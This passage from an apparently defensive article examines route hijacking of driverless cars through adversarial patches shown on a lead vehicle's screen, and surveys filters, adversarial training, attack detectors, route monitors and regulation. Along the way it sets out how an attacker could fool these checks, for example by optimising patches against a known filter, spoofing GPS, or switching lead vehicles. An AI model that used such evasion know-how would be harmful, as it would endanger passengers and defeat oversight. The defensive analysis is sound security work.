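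At the second junction, the attack and the target point conflict again. The target point now lies around an ordinary left turn, which the model has trained on many times, so it may influence the model more than a point behind the car would. To take the car five blocks east, the attacker has to override the target point five times. At the 92% success rate per junction estimated from the simulations, he would succeed about 66% of the time, but the 92% comes from tests with fixed target points and may not apply here.

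Rerouting also leaves a record of repeated missed turns, which an operator could use to detect the attack, but the record alone doesn't stop the car or alert anyone.

### Remote staff and sleeping passengers

Robotaxi companies employ people who can help a car from a distance, but Waymo's probably wouldn't notice a hijacking. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress its remote staff don't passively watch vehicles to see when they should step in. The car contacts them when it meets an ambiguous situation, though it can reject their advice and usually resolves the question by itself. Following another vehicle along a clear road would not obviously trigger a request for help, even if the car had been hijacked.

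There are also far too few staff to watch every trip. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles providing over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 vehicles, or less than two minutes of staff time per ride.

Remote staff could become important if the hijacking went wrong. In one of JackZebra's failures, both vehicles stopped in the middle of a junction, and a car stopped there might well request help. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* describes how Waymo's staff can then see live video from the car's exterior cameras and suggest a lane or a path. They would see the vehicle ahead and its screen, but would have little reason to be suspicious of an advertisement on it.

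Tesla allows its staff to do more. They step in when the passenger or the driving system asks for help. As a last resort they can take direct control, but only if the car is moving at 3 km/h or less, and they can then drive it at up to 16 km/h, according to Independent en Español's *Tesla reconoció que, en “raras ocasiones”, sus robotaxis pueden ser manejados*. They therefore couldn't take over while the car was following an attacker at normal city speed. Early in 2026, Tesla also seemed to have people following its robotaxis in another car for the whole trip, as Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports. Someone in that car could notice a wrong turn immediately, but a second car for every taxi is hardly practical for a large fleet.

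It is hard to say how often a person looks at any particular car. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reports that seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to tell US senator Edward Markey how often their staff step in. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

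This leaves the passenger, who can ask for help if the car goes the wrong way, unless they are asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on a late-night ride home and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. He wouldn't have noticed a wrong turn. A 911 call about a passenger who doesn't wake up might also come only after the car has reached the attacker's destination.

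### Is the exposure growing or shrinking?

This evidence could mean that cars are becoming easier to hijack. In the leaderboard study, hand-written rules stopped attacks that had already misled the model. A developer who removes such rules because they cause errors in ordinary driving also removes a defense against attacks. Dropping lidar and radar to save money makes the car depend more on its cameras.

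Shared components could also weaken the protection that secret weights provide. SimLingo builds on a general image-and-text model that anyone can download, and AFM succeeded against SimLingo using gradients from its image encoder alone. If a commercial developer started from a public model, an attacker would already have an earlier version of the image encoder. But further training changes the weights, and Zeng and colleagues attacked the encoder as it was after SimLingo's training. They did not show that the original public version would have been similar enough for the attack to work.

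The other reading is that a complete vehicle is much harder to attack than a model. Most published sign attacks failed on commercial cars, and steering attacks failed on TCP once its own rules were active. This reading is better supported for today's robotaxis, because its evidence includes the only tests on commercial vehicles, while the evidence that vehicles are becoming more exposed comes from simulation and digital attacks. But the commercial-vehicle tests involved traffic signs, not steering, and supervision strengthens the case less than the companies' staffing might suggest.

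A car's protection also depends on whether it has a human driver and whether attackers can study its driving model. Openpilot, the driver-assistance program from the Dirty Road Patch experiments, is open source, but a human driver is there to take over. A robotaxi has no driver, but its model is secret. The most exposed vehicle would be a driverless car running a published model. JackZebra attacked this kind of car in simulation.

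## What could detect or stop a route hijack?

A screen on the car ahead changes neither the victim's position nor its planned route, so comparing the two is probably the best defence against a hijack. This check would work whether the victim was responding to the patches or just following the lead vehicle. Sun and colleagues recommend such checks but don't test them. In the later version of their paper, they test a filter that cleans the camera image, but their results don't show that it works.

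### Cleaning the camera image

An optimised patch usually packs sharp, irregular changes of colour into a small area. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a filter on this observation. For each pixel, local gradient smoothing (LGS) measures how abruptly the brightness changes from one pixel to the next, on a scale from 0 for the flattest part of the image to 1 for the sharpest edge. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, keeps the values in blocks that average more than 0.1, and sets the rest to zero. With $\hat{g}$ for the resulting map and $\lambda$ for the strength of the filter, the cleaned image is

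$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda\,\hat{g}).$$

Despite its name, the filter darkens pixels instead of blurring them. At $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with an edge value of 0.4 drops in brightness from 0.9 to 0.07. Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 photographs to test the filter on an image classifier. The table gives the percentage the classifier labelled correctly.

| Filter | No patch | Patch on 2% of the image | Patch on 4% of the image |
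|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| LGS ($\lambda = 2.3$) | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 61.8 | 59.5 | 55.3 |
| Light JPEG compression | 74.4 | 18.1 | 2.1 |

LGS almost cancels the effect of these patches and lowers accuracy on clean photographs by less than 5 percentage points. The loss could be larger for driving, because lane markings have sharp edges too. If a white line crosses a block and its two edges each fill one of the 15 columns with a value of 0.8, the block averages 0.107, which is high enough for the filter to turn both edges black.

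Sun and colleagues used a variant that blurs the suspicious areas. It took 10.7 milliseconds per frame, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames per second. Successful hijacks fell from 13 to 9 of 14 routes, and the compliance rate fell from 96.7% to 92.1%.

Fourteen routes are too few to establish this effect, although it looks useful. If the filter made no difference and 22 of the 28 runs still succeeded, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

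The failures are also odd, because four of the five came after the victim had followed 98% to 99% of the attack route. On a three-junction route of average length, the last 2% is 3.5 metres, which is within the usual 6-metre limit for success. Those four victims had gone almost exactly where the attacker wanted, and if they counted as successes, the score would be 13 of 14 with or without the filter. They also explain little of the fall in compliance. The victims lost about 64 percentage points in total over all 14 routes, and these four account for at most 8.

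The filter may not even have changed the image. Its published settings include a Gaussian blur with a width ($\sigma$) of 0.2. If the unit is pixels, the weight of a directly neighbouring pixel relative to the central one is

$$e^{-1/(2 \times 0.2^2)} = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004.$$

That would change a pixel by less than a hundredth of one brightness level, and the change would disappear when the software rounds the value. The difference between 13 and 9 would then have to come from something other than the blur, such as variation between runs.

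A stronger setting would still have to withstand an attacker who knows about the filter. Naseer and colleagues tested LGS against a method for attacking filtered models and found it more resistant than the other filters they tried, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats this result. But according to *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), an attacker can easily break LGS by treating the filter as part of the model when he optimises the patch. JackZebra's attacker prepares his patches in advance, so the extra computing time this requires wouldn't delay him on the road.

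Diffusion-based cleaning is more thorough. It adds random noise to the camera image until the noise hides the attacker's pattern, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture. One such method, DiffPure, takes about 200 milliseconds per frame, according to Sun and colleagues. With that delay, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would start braking for a pedestrian 2 metres later. Noise strong enough to hide a high-contrast patch would probably also hide a distant traffic light, and the generative model might then reconstruct the light in the wrong colour.

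*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) proposes a more targeted repair, in which software locates the patch and then fills the area using its surroundings. This could help against a hijack because the attacker's screen stays in one place on the back of a vehicle. But the repair would have to keep the vehicle visible in the image, or the victim might drive into it.

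### Retraining the driving model

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data along with the correct answers. For a hijack, the developer would look for the model weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(y,\ f_\theta(x \odot (1-m) + \delta \odot m,\ s)\big)\right].$$

Here $y$ is the path to the passenger's destination and $s$ contains the speed and the target point. This is JackZebra's min-max optimisation with the roles reversed. The patch $\delta$ is now chosen to do as much harm as possible, and the developer adjusts the model until the harm is small.

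Suppose that in the six-pixel steering model from the first section, training halves the weights of the two pixels under the patch, from 10 and −8 to 5 and −4. The best patch for steering right then turns the car by 5.2 degrees instead of 10.2. But the model also reacts half as strongly to anything real that appears in those pixels, such as a car swerving into the lane.

A developer could reduce this drawback by training the model to give more weight to the target point at junctions, but models that rely heavily on target points sometimes cut across corners to reach them.

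Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. If finding each harmful patch takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The 2023 inpainting paper calls the method unrealistic because the developer has to retrain the entire network whenever a new kind of attack appears. That is a fair objection for a fleet that needs new safety tests after every update, though a single round of adversarial training could still make a hijack harder.

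An attacker with a copy of the retrained model can optimise new patches against it. Whether they work depends on how closely they resemble the patches used in training. There seems to be no published test of adversarial training against a route hijack, so we don't know how much it would help.

### A detector that runs beside the model

A developer can add a second network that only decides whether the images look attacked, instead of making the driving model more robust. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes one for end-to-end driving systems. It takes the current and previous images from the left, centre and right cameras and condenses each image into 64 numbers. One Transformer block compares the three cameras' overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the current images as normal or as one of three known attacks.

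The first of these attacks uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The second adds ghost objects to the digital image, and the third uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured stripes. The blur was the most damaging. On a 1,130-metre route in CARLA, blurring every frame cut the driving score of TransFuser, the camera-and-lidar model, from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only every eleventh frame cut it to 36.

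AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, at 0.16 milliseconds each. An older detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1% with about twenty times as many parameters. These results are weak evidence that either detector would catch JackZebra, because none of the three attacks tested is a patch. Sahu and colleagues also trained AD² on labelled examples of the same attacks they later tested. When they tried a method that learns only what normal images look like, it detected the blurred images but missed the ghost objects and most of the coloured stripes, which suggests that detecting an unfamiliar attack is much harder.

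AD²'s checks are also poorly suited to detecting a screen on a vehicle. The screen is a real object, so it appears in the right place in every camera that covers it and moves smoothly from frame to frame. The picture changes abruptly when JackZebra switches patches, but advertising screens also change pictures abruptly.

Even with a perfect score on the test, which included 1,780 normal samples, the detector's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds, so a car would need to wait for several detections before reacting.

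Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce outdoors. A hijacker with a screen doesn't have this difficulty, since he can show any picture. If he had a copy of the detector, he could optimise his patches against both the detector and the driving model at once.

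### Comparing the car's position with its route

A route monitor doesn't need to recognise an attack. It estimates the car's position from satellite signals, motion sensors and a map, and measures the distance to the planned route. Suppose the car should turn left but drives straight on at speed $v$, and the road it takes leaves the planned road at an angle $\alpha$ of up to 90 degrees. An alarm set to a distance $D$ sounds after

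$$t = \frac{D}{v \sin\alpha}.$$

Suppose an alarm sounds when the car is 15 metres from its planned road. At 10 metres per second, it would sound 1.5 seconds after a missed turn if the roads meet at a right angle, and after 3 seconds if they fork at 30 degrees. The average one-junction attack route in the JackZebra experiments is 68 metres long, so the alarm could sound before the victim reached the attacker's destination.

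The alarm is hard to interpret because cars also miss turns for harmless reasons, such as a lorry blocking the turning lane. After a miss, live rerouting resets the distance to the route to zero. A monitor that uses only the latest route therefore treats each wrong turn in a hijack as a separate harmless miss. To avoid this, the monitor has to record earlier misses.

A rule that counts repeated missed turns behind the same vehicle would remove most false alarms. The table illustrates this for a fleet with 400,000 rides a week, about the size of Waymo's. It assumes that a car harmlessly misses its turn at 1% of junctions, that a ride includes 20 junctions, and that the same vehicle is still ahead at the next junction a third of the time.

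| Alarm rule | Rides with a false alarm | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| One missed turn | 18% | About 73,000 |
| Two in a row behind the same vehicle | 0.06% | About 250 |

Staff could look into 250 alarms a week, but not 73,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because harmless misses aren't independent. A road closure can send a line of cars around the same diversion, and each car will often follow the same vehicle throughout. The monitor should therefore also check whether the planned exit was open, because a car that twice passes an open exit is much more suspicious than one that twice passes a closed exit.

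Poor positioning causes false alarms too. Tall buildings can reflect satellite signals and shift a receiver's estimated position by tens of metres, which would set off a 15-metre alarm even when the car is on its route. Raising the threshold to 50 metres would avoid many of these false alarms but delay the alarm for a real hijack to 5 seconds. It would also miss a hijack onto a service road alongside the main road. Robotaxis that locate themselves by matching lidar data to a detailed map should have fewer of these false alarms.

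The two-miss rule can't stop a hijack that needs only one wrong turn, and an attacker who knows the rule could have a second vehicle take over between junctions. A check on the remaining distance over the whole trip would be harder to evade, because it works whichever vehicle is in front. If the hotel was 5 kilometres away at the start and is still 5 kilometres away after ten minutes of driving, something is wrong. This check would reveal a long diversion, but it is too slow to prevent an ambush nearby.

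The attacker could also fake the satellite signal so that the car's measured position stays on its route and raises no alarm. *SpecGuard* (2024), a study of how robotic vehicles can recover from sensor attacks, tests false GPS offsets of 1 to 50 metres, a range that includes the 15-metre threshold. Faking the signal would require a transmitter as well as a screen, and the false position would have to agree with the car's wheel and motion sensors.

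### The closest tests of a route monitor

Nobody seems to have tested a route monitor against JackZebra, but two 2026 studies test parts of the idea. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for false satellite signals. A vision-language model uses four seconds of video and the changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn to classify the car as turning left, turning right, going straight or standing still. At a turn, the software compares the last eight frames with the expected direction and raises an alarm if fewer than four agree.

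The researchers trained the model on 820 clips from Japan and tested it on recordings of drives through Tuscaloosa, Alabama, after adding spoofing to them. It detected every wrong-turn attack and took an average of 65 to 73 milliseconds per four-second window. The model identified 95% of manoeuvres correctly with video and 82% to 86% without it. The result without video is encouraging for hijack detection, because a patch can't affect the motion sensors.

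However, the detector would have to be modified to catch a hijack. In a spoofing attack, the false satellite position disagrees with the car's real observed motion. In a hijack, both are real and show the car going straight on, so only the planned route disagrees with them. Aldeen and colleagues write that the expected turn comes from the "GNSS/route planner", but for a hijack it has to come from the route planner. The published rule also checks only for expected left or right turns, so it would miss a car that turns when it should go straight. Their study doesn't cover attacks on the camera.

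Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, test a monitor meant to reject faulty commands before the car obeys them. They gave a simulated car a mission with checkpoints, forbidden areas and limited fuel, then inserted faulty commands. A fault might make the car skip a checkpoint while still driving safely, much as a hijacked car misses its turn. The monitor predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the car obeys a command. If the mission would become impossible or the car unsafe, the monitor rejects the command and starts a fallback that slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The table compares four of the setups, each over 108 runs.

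| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% |
| Current state of the mission | 44% | 41% |
| Predicted safety and mission | 73% | 59% |

A monitor that checks only for unsafe driving detected none of the mission faults. It would probably do no better against a hijacker who wants the car to drive normally. The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults, but often too late to save the mission.

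To detect a hijack, a monitor would have to base its prediction on the driving model's waypoints, because the navigation commands are correct and the error comes later. TCP's waypoints reach two seconds ahead. If they lead past the planned exit, the monitor could flag the error before the car leaves its route. This resembles TCP's rule about target points, but checking only which exit the waypoints lead to would still let the car steer around a parked lorry.

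In runs without any fault, the monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. It rejected 8% with the setting that Tsai and Hariri recommend. These figures seem to come from only six runs per setting, so they are rough. The faults tested were also random, while an attacker who knew the monitor would look for faults it misses.

### What the car should do after an alarm

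The fallback was the weak point in Tsai and Hariri's tests. It had started in all 30 runs where their monitor failed to save the mission, and 24 of those runs involved a driving-safety failure. A car that detects a hijack but responds badly could therefore put the passenger in more danger than the hijack would.

Dropping back is the mildest response. If the victim drives 3 metres per second slower than the lead vehicle, the gap grows from 12 to 36 metres in eight seconds, and a screen 1.5 metres wide shrinks from 84 to 28 pixels in the camera image. JackZebra's lead vehicle matches the victim's speed, so it would slow down too. But that would expose the attacker, because ordinary drivers don't brake whenever the car behind them does. The victim could therefore slow down slightly to test for an attack before responding more strongly.

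Changing lanes would leave the screen well inside the camera's view. From a neighbouring lane 3.5 metres to the side, a screen 12 metres ahead is only 16 degrees off centre. The patches might work less well from there, but the victim would have to overtake or turn off to escape them completely. A driving model under attack may not be able to turn off, so another controller would have to do it, preferably one that steers by map and lidar.

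Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe stop or automatic parking as future work. A stop ends the hijack, but it leaves the passenger in a stationary car with the attacker just ahead, which may be what a robber wants. Anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop a taxi at will. It would be safer for another controller to drive the car to a busy, well-lit place, and for the car to stop immediately only if that isn't possible.

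Too much caution can keep a car from finishing its route even without an attack. Interfuser, another driving model in Sahu and colleagues' tests, has a safety controller that limits its actions. It generally held up better than TransFuser under attack, but on a normal drive it stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

An alert could tell the passenger that the car has missed two turns and offer a button to call for help. This would cost almost nothing to add, but it wouldn't help a passenger who is asleep. Remote staff are more reliable if the alarm includes the reason for it, such as a map showing that the car missed two clear exits while following the same vehicle.

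Human help takes time, though. If someone needs 30 seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels another 300 metres, which is longer than the average attack route in any of the JackZebra experiments. Staff could interrupt a hijack that takes a car across town, but a short one would end before they could act.

### Do the cybersecurity standards cover this attack?

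UN Regulation No. 155 and the international standard ISO/SAE 21434 deal with the cybersecurity of road vehicles. Both can in principle apply to manipulated surroundings, but neither specifies a test for adversarial patches.

Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type before they can get approval to sell it. An annex lists threats they must consider. The entries closest to a route hijack concern false messages, including satellite signals, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. None clearly covers a picture placed in front of a working camera. But manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and a published hijacking method would be hard to leave out. The regulation applies in the European Union and some other countries, but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify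 their own vehicles.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry out such an assessment. Engineers identify what needs protecting, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and how feasible the attack is. They could list the car's arrival at the right destination as something to protect and a screen on another vehicle as a way to attack it. The rating would depend heavily on whether an attacker could get hold of the driving model. If the engineers judged that unlikely, they could accept the risk without adding a defence. A manufacturer could therefore probably comply with both documents without testing its car against a patch.
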